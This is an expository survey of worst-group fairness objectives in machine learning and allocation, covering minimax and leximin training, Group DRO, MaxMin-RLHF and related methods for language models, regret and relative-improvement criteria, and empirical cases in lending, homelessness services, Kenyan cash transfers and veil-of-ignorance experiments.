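### Experiments with minimax training

Diana and colleagues compared minimax with equal error on COMPAS data about 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The models predicted who would reoffend within two years, and the groups were defined by both race and sex. Under minimax, the largest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Under the equal-error method, every group had an error between 0.38 and 0.39. Equalising therefore led to roughly 55 to 65 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people in the group that did worst under minimax.

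The researchers measured these errors on their training data and with only one type of classifier. They chose that type because the equal-error method, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, sometimes needs negative weights, which many standard classifiers can't use.

The result also makes equality look more harmful to the worst-off group than it has to be. A designer who knew everyone's group could use the procedure that Martinez and colleagues describe to equalise the errors at about 0.325 without making the worst-off group any worse off. The extra 0.06 came from the method and the type of classifier, not from equality itself.

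A test on bicycle rentals in Seoul is cleaner, though it raises no issue of fairness. Diana and colleagues predicted how many bicycles people would rent each hour, with the four seasons as groups. They used linear regression, so their guarantee applied in full. Switching from minimax to equal error raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the worst season and changed nothing else.

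They also held back a quarter of the bicycle data to test the model on examples it had not seen. The errors for all four seasons were nearly the same as in training. In a similar test on detecting attacks in internet traffic, the largest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on new data. Both errors are tiny, but a different group was worst-off on the new data, so the group a designer protects in training may not be the one that does worst later.

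Diana and colleagues also built a relaxed version of the game for the floor constraint, which caps every group's error at γ. The learner minimises the sum of (s(g) + λ(g))·L(g), where s(g) is the group's population share. The regulator starts every λ at 0, raises it when the group's error is above γ and lowers it when the error is below γ, but never below 0. A group that stays under the cap therefore gets no extra weight. The guarantee is much weaker than for plain minimax. For four groups and ε = 0.05, the worst-case bound is about 16.6 million rounds, compared with 278 for plain minimax.

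The cap is essential when the aim is to limit one kind of mistake. In the COMPAS data, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they don't. Plain minimax could reduce every group's false-positive rate to zero by making the useless prediction that nobody would reoffend. With no cap, the largest false-positive rate in any group was about 0.37. Capping that rate at 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and capping it at zero raised the overall error to 0.44.

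### Leximin and a weaker regulator

In the minimax game, the weight gradually moves to the groups tied for the highest error, so reducing other groups' errors does little to improve the learner's objective. Leximin also counts those groups' errors, but Diana and colleagues found that tiny measurement errors can completely change the result of leximin training.

In their example, a designer can randomly mix two models that serve three groups. The first model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for the three groups, and the second has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. Exact leximin allows only the first model, because any use of the second raises the largest error rate above 50%. But if the designer estimates the lowest achievable maximum as 50.1%, an equal mixture becomes acceptable, with error rates of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. A mistake of 0.1 points therefore lowers the second group's error rate from 50% to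 25% and raises the third's from 0% to 25%. Since designers always estimate error rates from limited data, they can't rely on an exact version of the rule.

Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate leximin that allows for such mistakes. They also replace the limit on the second-highest error with limits on the sum of errors for every pair of groups, then for every set of three, and so on. The number of limits grows exponentially with the number of groups, but the algorithm only has to find the limit that the current model exceeds by the most. They prove that a model that is approximately leximin on a large enough sample will also be approximately leximin for the population.

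A designer may instead want an objective less extreme than minimax. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, obtains several by limiting the regulator's choices. He describes the game as a version of Rawls's original position, in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides who the designer will be in it. An opponent who can choose freely picks the worst-off position, so the designer should use maximin. If the opponent has to give every position the same chance, the designer should maximise average utility, as Harsanyi argued. Cousins shows that other restrictions on the opponent produce weights that depend on rank, as in Buchak's theory.

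In the scan example, suppose the regulator must give each of the three groups at least a quarter of the weight, so no group can get more than half. The version with errors of (12, 18, 24) scores 0.5 × 24 + 0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 12 = 19.5. The lowest-average version, (5, 10, 30), scores 18.75, and (7, 13, 27) scores 18.5, the lowest of all five. The designer therefore chooses a compromise between the lowest-average and minimax versions. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) studies a similar restriction, in which a parameter limits how far the weights can move from equal.

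### Small groups and missing labels

Researchers who train neural networks usually call the minimax objective group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. A common test uses photographs of land birds and water birds. Most of the water birds appear in front of water, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird and misclassify the few water birds photographed on land.

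A large network can also memorise its training examples. Once it makes no mistakes on any group in training, the training method has no errors left to correct, even if the network still relies on backgrounds to classify new photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says researchers address this by penalising large weights and stopping training early. It reports that Group DRO improves results for the worst-off group on new data, but needs a group label for every training and validation example.

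Small groups are difficult for any method, because the gap between a group's training error and its error on new data shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size. The gap could be about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for one of 10,000. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with limited data, no training method can always avoid unequal performance across groups, even where a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. This is a worst-case result, and a designer can do better by assuming, for example, that the groups resemble each other in some way.

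Noise in the estimates can also mislead the regulator. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats sets of mathematics problems as groups, so that a language model trains more on problems it often gets wrong. In a small study, a model given ordinary training solved 33.9 per cent of the problems in the worst group at the first attempt. One version of worst-group training raised this to 37.7 per cent, but concentrated its weight on about 12 groups. A version that corrected for noisy estimates spread the weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6 per cent.

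Protecting the worst-off group is harder when a model must also protect people's privacy. Differential privacy restricts how much a model can reveal about any one person, mainly by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise. Several studies have found that this makes models less fair. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) presents a method that adjusts how often training samples each group and how strictly it limits the influence of examples. In its experiments, the method was more accurate for the worst-off group than earlier private methods, with no loss of overall accuracy.

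Sometimes the designer has no group labels but can still protect every group above a certain size. If a group makes up at least 10 per cent of the population, its average loss can't be higher than the average loss among the worst-served 10 per cent of individuals. The designer can therefore minimise this upper limit without knowing who belongs to which group. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues used a related bound in 2018.

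This protection is very conservative. The worst-served tenth includes people from every group who were just unlucky and people whose records are wrong, so training may focus mostly on cases that nobody could predict. With a 0-or-1 loss and an overall error of 15 per cent, everyone in the worst-served tenth has a loss of 1, so the bound guarantees only that no group's error exceeds 100 per cent, which is always true.

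Evan Liu and colleagues proposed another approach in 2021, which is to train a model twice and give extra weight the second time to the examples it got wrong the first time. They still needed group labels for a small set of examples to choose the settings. Group labels are hard to avoid completely, because without any, a designer can't check whether the worst-off group has benefited.

### Language models for users who disagree

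Developers can also use worst-group training when groups want different things. They often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences, so larger groups count for more.

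In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposed preferences, then measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, so predictions for the smaller group were less accurate than random guessing.

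MaxMin-RLHF gives each group u its own reward model, r(u), and trains the language model for the group with the lowest average reward:

maximise over π: min over u of [average of r(u) over π's answers] − β·KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the language model, π₀ is the model before this training, KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model to serve that group better. This is more abrupt than Diana and colleagues' regulator, which changes the groups' weights gradually.

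Chakraborty and colleagues sort users into groups without knowing beforehand which group each user belongs to. Their program starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each model on the users assigned to it and repeats both steps. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated users correctly. However, the researchers had set the number of groups to two and given the groups clearly different tastes.

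For their main test, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three pairs of opposed preferences. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. The table gives these win rates in per cent, with the larger group first where the sizes differ.

| Pair of preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, groups of 10 to 1 |
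|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

In every pair, MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups than either of the single reward models in the table. Single reward models trained on groups with size ratios of 2 to 1 or 6 to 1 sometimes did slightly better than MaxMin-RLHF for the larger group, but always worse for the smaller one. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5 points for the first pair, 0.8 for the second and 2.9 for the third. With only 50 test questions, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also played the users and judged the answers, so it is unclear how well the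 method would serve real people.

### Problems with MaxMin-RLHF and alternatives

MaxMin-RLHF compares rewards across groups, but its reward models learn only from comparisons between answers. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would not change any prediction about which answer its members prefer, but it could change which group has the lowest average reward and therefore which group the training helps. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward model gives every answer a lower score than the others do, the other groups will have little influence on training. *MPO* puts the scores on a common scale first, so the choice of scale affects which group counts as worst-off.

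Wang and colleagues also avoid most of the computation that reinforcement learning requires. They start with models already trained for one preference each and combine the models' probabilities for each answer, weighted to maximise the lowest normalised reward. Their largest test used preferences for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. With a strong penalty for departing from the original model, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1 per cent for their method, 50.0 per cent for averaging the three specialised models and 46.1 per cent for MaxMin-RLHF. The model trained only to be helpful also did better than MaxMin-RLHF, with a lowest win rate of 47.6 per cent. With a weaker penalty, the three methods that combine preferences had lowest win rates within two points of each other, all below 50 per cent.

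So a method that aims to raise the worst result does not necessarily raise it the most. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because MaxMin-RLHF used publicly available reward models, while the other methods combined models the researchers had trained on an existing set of human preferences. The three preferences were also qualities of an answer, not groups of users.

A more serious problem for a method meant to protect minorities is that it works poorly when the minority is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) argue that a reward model trained only on a small group's choices will be inaccurate, so the language model learns to satisfy a poor estimate of what the group wants. Their alternative uses everybody's data to learn the tastes that groups share, and uses each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives to each taste. They tested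 both methods on writing film reviews and solving school mathematics problems, with simulated preferences. The table shows how well the answers satisfied the minority (higher is better).

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared tastes | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
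| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods fell well short of maximin training with perfect knowledge of the groups' preferences, which scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Sharing data helped at every minority size in the review task. In the mathematics task it helped only when the minority was 10 per cent or less, and MaxMin-RLHF was better at 15 and 20 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues designed the simulated groups to have something in common, such as a liking for short reviews or correct answers. If a minority shared little with the majority, other people's data would be less useful.

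Developers can also choose a less extreme objective than maximin. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of methods for combining rewards. MaxMin-RLHF is a limiting case of this family, much as maximin is the limiting case of the formula with the inequality-aversion parameter.

All these methods produce one model for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead let the system give different answers to different users, since chatbots with user accounts often have some information about the person asking. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user, and the groups can overlap. It is designed to do nearly as well for each group as the best single policy for that group, where a policy can be a fixed random mixture of answers. This is a stronger goal than minimax, which can leave a group much worse off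 than it could be as long as some other group is even worse off.

They measure success by distortion, which is the benefit a group would get from its own best fixed policy divided by the benefit it actually gets. A score of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that policy, and higher scores are worse. One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and knowledge of coffee. Their method gave the worst-off group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that learned one policy for everybody from what the population as a whole liked. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so the standard method was worse for the worst-off group than random choice.

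In a second experiment, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method and 1.36 with the standard one. Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory. They chose the groups after looking at about a tenth of the data, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. Both studies involved choosing among a few fixed options, which is much simpler than training a language model to write its own answers.

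This method still needs more comparisons to protect smaller groups. For a given level of accuracy, the number is inversely proportional to the group's share of users, so protecting a group of 1 per cent takes ten times as many as protecting a group of 10 per cent. The system also has to know which groups a user belongs to when it answers. A lender that is not allowed to use race or sex in its decisions could not use this method to serve those groups differently, and would still need a single model for everyone.

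## Which outcome and which baseline: where worst-group objectives go wrong

Minimax compares groups by their error rates and ignores how low each group's rate could have been. Suppose a hospital wants software to diagnose a disease that is harder to recognise in older patients. The lowest error rate of any available model is 5 per cent for younger patients and 30 per cent for older ones. Model X has error rates of 6 per cent for younger patients and 31 per cent for older ones, while model Y has rates of 25 and 30 per cent. Minimax selects Y because its highest error rate is 30 per cent and X's is 31. Compared with X, Y misdiagnoses 19 more of every 100 younger patients and one fewer of every 100 older ones.

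### Measuring each group against its own best

Minimax regret avoids this result. A group's regret is the difference between its error and the lowest error, L*(g), that any available model could give it:

regret(g) = L(g) − L*(g).

The designer chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest. Han and colleagues propose a different criterion, maximin relative improvement. It starts from a baseline error, L₀(g), such as the error from guessing, and measures how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

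ρ(g) = (L₀(g) − L(g)) ÷ (L₀(g) − L*(g)).

A group scores 1 if its error is as low as possible, 0 if the model matches the baseline, and less than 0 if the model is worse. The designer maximises the smallest score. With a baseline error of 50 per cent for both groups, the two models compare as follows.

| Model | Errors (%) | Largest error | Regrets | Largest regret | Relative improvements | Smallest improvement |
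|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (6, 31) | 31 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.98, 0.95) | 0.95 |
| Y | (25, 30) | 30 | (20, 0) | 20 | (0.56, 1) | 0.56 |

Minimax regret and maximin relative improvement both select X, but they don't always agree. Han and colleagues used American census data to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age. Age was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gave relative improvements of −74 per cent for white workers and 82 per cent for non-white workers, so white workers got worse predictions than if the model had ignored age. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups a relative improvement of 57 per cent.

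Suppose knowing a worker's age can reduce the error by at most 1 unit for white workers and 10 units for non-white workers. Minimax regret leaves each group about 1.8 units short of its best, which is a small part of what non-white workers could gain but more than white workers could gain at all. Relative improvement leaves white workers 0.43 units short and non-white workers 4.3 units short.

### The bargaining argument

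Han and colleagues defend their criterion by treating the groups as players who must agree on one model and who get the baseline if they fail. Minimax, minimax regret and relative improvement then match solutions that game theorists had already studied. Relative improvement is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975. For two groups, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** No other available model Pareto-dominates the one the rule selects.
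- **Symmetry:** If the groups swap places, their results swap too.
- **Scale invariance:** Multiplying one group's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which model the rule selects.
- **Individual monotonicity:** If more models become available and the other group's best achievable error stays the same, a group never ends up worse off.

No rule satisfies all four when there are three or more groups, so Han and colleagues use a leximin version with a weaker form of monotonicity.

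Their criterion also never makes a group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a score of 0, so the highest possible minimum can't be below 0. Minimax regret has no such guarantee, as the white workers' −74 per cent shows.

Scale invariance is the most questionable of the axioms. It makes sense if we can't compare a unit of loss in one group with a unit in another. But in North Dakota, both groups' errors are on the same scale. Switching from minimax regret to relative improvement lowers the error for white workers by about 1.3 units and raises it for non-white workers by about 2.5. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally for everyone could reasonably object. Han and colleagues suggest that designers decide which axioms matter in their setting and choose the criterion accordingly. They don't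 claim that their own criterion is always best.

The choice often matters, because groups commonly differ in how predictable they are. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of a state, a division of workers by race or sex, and a single feature such as education. The possible improvement was similar for both groups in only 27 per cent of these combinations, and it differed by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent. A model with many features might show smaller differences.

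### Who sets the baseline and the best achievable error

Relative improvement depends on the baseline. Han and colleagues recommend a simple one, such as predicting the average for everyone, but also allow an existing model that uses less information. Suppose the baseline is the hospital's old software, with errors of (50, 32). Model X would then achieve 0.98 of the possible improvement for younger patients but only half for older ones, whose error it lowers by 1 point out of a possible 2. Model Y's smallest improvement would still be 0.56, so the criterion would now select Y.

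A more serious problem is that the best achievable error may reflect poor data or past injustice. Perhaps the software does badly on older patients because the hospital rarely included them in its studies. If better data could reduce their lowest error from 30 to 10 per cent, the regrets would be (1, 21) for X and (20, 20) for Y, and the smallest relative improvements would be 0.48 and 0.50, so both criteria would switch to Y. By taking 30 per cent as the best possible, the hospital would be mistaking the effect of its own neglect for a limit on how accurate the software can be for older patients.

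Minimax doesn't discount a high error in this way, but using it doesn't supply the missing data. With today's data, choosing Y still harms many younger patients to help very few older ones. The hospital could reasonably use X for now and treat the 30 per cent as a reason to collect better data. But it should not report a regret of 1 point as evidence that it is serving older patients well.

### Scarce resources and poor records

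Similar problems arise when a designer allocates something scarce. The max-min rule of Bachmat and Livni Navon compares groups by the share of all their members who both need the good and get it. It agrees with equal opportunity when need is equally common in every group. Both rules can reduce the number of people in need who get the good when the designer knows much more about one group than another. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group are ill. The clinic has good records for group A, so 80 per cent of the people it selects from A are ill. Its records for group B are poor, so only 20 per cent of those it selects from B are ill.

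| Rule | Appointments for A and B | Ill people reached in A and B | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | 80 |
| Max-min fairness or equal opportunity | 20 and 80 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 and 50 | 40 and 10 | 50 |

If A had 200 ill people instead of 100 and nothing else changed, equal opportunity would give A about 33 appointments and B about 67, reaching about 27 ill people in A and 13 in B. Max-min fairness would still reach 16 in each group.

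Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from max-min fairness and equal opportunity has no limit. Suppose each group had 10,000 members, 100 of them ill as before, and the clinic could not tell who in B was ill. Only 1 in 100 of the people it selected from B would be ill. To find the same number of ill people in each group, it would have to give B about 99 of the 100 appointments, and it would find about two ill people in total.

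They consider two less extreme rules. For groups of equal size, proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' benefits. With two such groups and accurate risk estimates, it always reaches at least half as many people in need as the total-maximising rule. The other rule, achievable equal opportunity, compares the number of ill people reached in each group with the number the clinic could reach by giving that group every appointment. In the table's example, the clinic could reach at most 80 ill people in A or 20 in B, so it would again divide the appointments equally. With two groups, this rule also always reaches at least half of the maximum total.

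Achievable equal opportunity is in effect relative improvement with a baseline of no appointments, so it is open to the same objection. The clinic could reach only 20 of the 100 ill people in B because B's records are poor. The rule puts B at a disadvantage for this, since the clinic would reach 40 of the 100 ill people in A and only 10 in B. Bachmat and Livni Navon, whose rule this is, note that the quality of medical histories differs between demographic groups.

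Maximising the product also selects the same option when one group's benefits are rescaled, whereas max-min fairness may not. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), a study inspired by digital health programmes, gives an example in which dividing a budget between two groups can produce benefits of (5, 4), (3, 8) or (1, 12). Max-min fairness selects the first, the product rule the second and the total-maximising rule the third. If we measure the first group's benefits in units a tenth as large, the options become (50, 4), (30, 8) and (10, 12). Max-min fairness switches to the third option, but the product rule still selects the second. *FairFRESH* (2026), which recommends food to households that share a pantry, similarly notes that the max-min rule can favour a member simply because that person's benefits are on a smaller scale.

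### From errors to welfare

An error rate treats all mistakes alike, although some of them help the person concerned. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, instead asked how good a model would be for someone who knew she would be one of the people it judged but not which one. Each person gets a benefit, b, that depends on both the prediction and the truth. A model's welfare is the average of

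b^α, with α between 0 and 1.

This is the earlier formula for inequality aversion with α = 1 − e, so a lower α means more priority for people with small benefits.

One of Heidari and colleagues' examples compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A designer who only wanted equality would choose the first model. So would one who followed maximin, because the worst-off person gets 0.02 more. Their measure favours the second model, which is much better for four of the five people. The inequality-aversion formula would favour the first only if e were about 65 or higher.

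Heidari and colleagues trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a minimum. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, they assigned a benefit of 1.5 to a wrong favourable prediction, 1 to a correct one and 0 to a wrong unfavourable one. Raising the minimum made benefits more equal between individuals and narrowed the differences in error rates between racial groups, but it reduced accuracy.

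Much of this improvement came from making favourable predictions about more people. This measure counts only the people the model judges, not possible victims of crime, so the best possible model by this measure predicts that nobody will reoffend. In a second experiment, on neighbourhood crime rates, the model met high welfare requirements mainly by adding a constant to every prediction, which does not reduce the difference between groups' average predictions.

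Measures of outcomes also leave out whether people had a say. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, imagine two children who both like the car's front seat best. One always gets her second choice, while the other alternates between the front seat and his last choice. Their average satisfaction might be equal even though only one ever gets the front seat.

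### When decisions change people's prospects

All these measures evaluate a policy on the current population. But a loan can help a borrower build a good credit record or leave her with a debt she can't repay. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed that lending rules designed to be fair could harm the disadvantaged group over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapt their model to ask when a fairer policy would eventually be better for the lender too.

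In their model, a lender sets a minimum credit score for each of two groups. It minimises a weighted sum of its own loss and a measure of unfairness:

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness.

The Rawlsian measure of unfairness is the higher of the two groups' rejection rates, and the egalitarian measure is the gap between them. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The lender then applies the same minimum scores to the new population, and the researchers compare the policies' results in this second round.

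Suppose the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, as in the main simulation. It breaks even on an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. Lending to someone just below that level costs little on average. If she repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer. If she defaults, her score falls and the lender can refuse her next time. Refusing her now would avoid the small expected loss but give up the chance of a better customer later.

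Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under the Rawlsian measure, a lender in this position should never give fairness zero or very small weight, because some fairer policy will do at least as well in the second round for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one. The result is weaker under the egalitarian measure, because the lender can also narrow the gap by rejecting more people from the advantaged group. It then holds only if the gains from the disadvantaged group outweigh the losses from turning away good customers.

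They tested this with simulations based on the credit scores of white and Black Americans. Under the Rawlsian measure, the lender lowered the minimum score for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants at about 600. Under the egalitarian measure, it raised the minimum for white applicants to 700 when λ was close to 0.4. The lender's second-round loss was then lowest when it ignored fairness altogether, so levelling down hurt the lender as well as the applicants it rejected.

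The case for fairness was stronger when repaying a loan raised a borrower's score more. In these simulations, a default always lowered the score by 150 points. The table shows the smallest value of λ that no fairer policy beat, and the minimum score for Black applicants at that value. That minimum was about 655 when the lender ignored fairness.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest λ that no fairer policy beat | Minimum score for Black applicants |
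|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These results leave out the lender's losses in the first round. They are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but lowering the minimum score from 655 to 550 could be expensive. A lender would need to know whether later profits make up for that, but the model covers only one round of changes. The model also assumes that lenders may set different minimum scores for different groups, which the law may forbid.

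Both measures of unfairness count any loan as good for the applicant, even one that ends in default. If repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150, a loan raises her score on average only if her chance of repaying is above two in three. Lending to people whose chances are between 67 and 83 per cent costs the lender money today but raises their scores on average. Lending to people whose chances are below 67 per cent lowers their scores on average, even though it reduces the rejection rate.

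Valdrighi and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an extreme case in which scores never rise and a default still lowers a score by 150 points. They judged the lender by its accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as a mistake. As the lender approved more Black applicants, some defaulted and their scores fell. The lender then refused them, and more of these refusals were correct. Both its accuracy and the fairness measure improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. When they counted only the lender's gains and losses on the loans it made, the apparent benefit to the lender disappeared.

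### Homelessness services

Agencies that house homeless people face these choices in practice. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) studied a regional system that offered emergency shelter, transitional housing and rapid rehousing. Using earlier estimates of each household's chance of successfully leaving homelessness with each service, they compared two ways of judging whether an allocation was fair to different groups. One measures how much households gained over the service that suited them least, and the other measures how far they fell short of the service that suited them best.

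Suppose, using invented figures, that the right service can raise families' chances by 30 percentage points and single people's by 10. An agency raises families' chances by 18 points and single people's by 6. Judged by gains, the agency seems to favour families. It seems to favour single people if judged by regret, the shortfall from each group's best possible result, because families fell 12 points short and single people only 4. By relative improvement, it treated both groups equally, since each got 60 per cent of the possible gain. Mashiat and colleagues prove that an allocation can equalise both gains and regrets only if the groups' largest possible gains are the same on average. In the actual records, whether the system appeared to favour households with children or those without depended on which of the two measures was used.

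Agencies can also work towards two objectives at once. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) notes that homelessness services usually give priority to the most vulnerable households, but evaluators often judge them by how many households stay housed. A caseworker who wants a good evaluation has a reason to choose the households that will benefit most, even if others are in greater need. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) presented policymakers with another option, maximising the number of people who leave homelessness while guaranteeing parity between racial groups. Someone still has to decide whether to equalise the rate at which people leave homelessness or the rate at which they receive housing support.

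Prioritizing one group can also create a gap between others. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) modelled priority rules for families and single adults using shelter data from a large North American city. If only 5 per cent of people in shelters could get housing, a refugee would appear to have a 26 per cent higher chance of getting it than a non-refugee.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

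The best evidence on what is lost by prioritising the worst-off comes from cash transfers in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) compares giving money to the most deprived households with giving it to those it would help most. According to a project summary of the same title, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each eligible household in a randomised trial across 653 villages. The researchers used data from almost 5,000 households to predict the transfers' effects on consumption, food security, income and assets.

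They found that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". If the poorest households had also gained the most, the planner would not have had to choose between reaching them and achieving the largest gains. The choice of objective therefore made a practical difference in this programme, although the finding doesn't refute maximin, which is itself extremely redistributive. A planner who gave the poor more moderate priority would also have to consider how much each household would gain.

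Predicting those gains is difficult. In an earlier version of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) reported that planners who used simpler prediction methods could reach different conclusions. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) used data from several randomised trials and found that choosing people by how much they would benefit worked much better than choosing those at highest risk, but only when the researchers could estimate the benefits accurately. To do so, they had to give the model some of the outcomes in advance, which no real agency could do. Most of the trials had too little data to predict who would benefit most.

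## What people choose when they do not know their own position

Estimates like those from Kenya show a planner what she would give up under each objective, but she still has to choose between them. Rawls thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the difference principle, and Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average utility. An experiment can show which principle real people favour when they don't know their own position, and whether they favour it out of caution or concern for others. It can't refute Rawls or Harsanyi outright, because both were writing about idealised choosers.

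### Choosing a rule for incomes

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland, who worked in groups of five. The researchers offered each group four principles for distributing income:

- **Maximise the floor:** Choose the distribution whose lowest income is highest. This was their version of the difference principle.
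- **Maximise the average:** Choose the distribution with the highest average income, as their version of Harsanyi's view.
- **Maximise the average with a floor constraint:** Do the same, but only among distributions that give everyone at least a minimum income, which the group sets.
- **Maximise the average with a range constraint:** Do the same, but only among distributions where the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit, which the group sets.

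In the basic version, each student first practised alone on sets of distributions like this one. The figures are yearly household incomes in dollars, and the averages are weighted by the size of each income class.

| Distribution | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
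| 2 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 23,500 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 27,000 | 28,000 | 29,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 13,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 | 25,000 | 19,000 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 3, and maximising the floor selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $10,000 selects distribution 2, and one of $12,000 selects distribution 1. The student then drew a slip from a bag to find out her income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. If she drew the lowest class, she got 60 cents after choosing to maximise the average and $1.30 after choosing to maximise the floor.

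The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. A principle needed unanimous support. The students knew that more money was at stake than in the practice rounds, but they had not seen the distributions the researchers would use. If they agreed on a principle, the researchers picked a distribution that fitted it and assigned each student to an income class at random. If they didn't, the researchers picked any distribution at random. Groups could also propose their own principles, except strict equality, which the instructions ruled out because it might be unachievable. A group could still have asked for the smallest possible income gap.

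| Choice | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Average with a floor constraint | 63 |
| Average | 10 |
| Average with a range constraint | 7 |
| Highest floor | 1 |
| No agreement | 7 |

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 chose a floor constraint and only one chose the difference principle. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

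Rawls's principle, the highest floor, also had little support when students ranked the principles privately and did not have to agree. Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored each ranking from 30 for first place to 0 for last. After the group decision, the floor constraint scored 26.0 on average, the plain average 16.0, the range constraint 10.6 and the highest floor 7.5. In discussion, many students worried about both poverty and incentives. One did not want to see people starve, but added, "I don't want anybody to limit my income".

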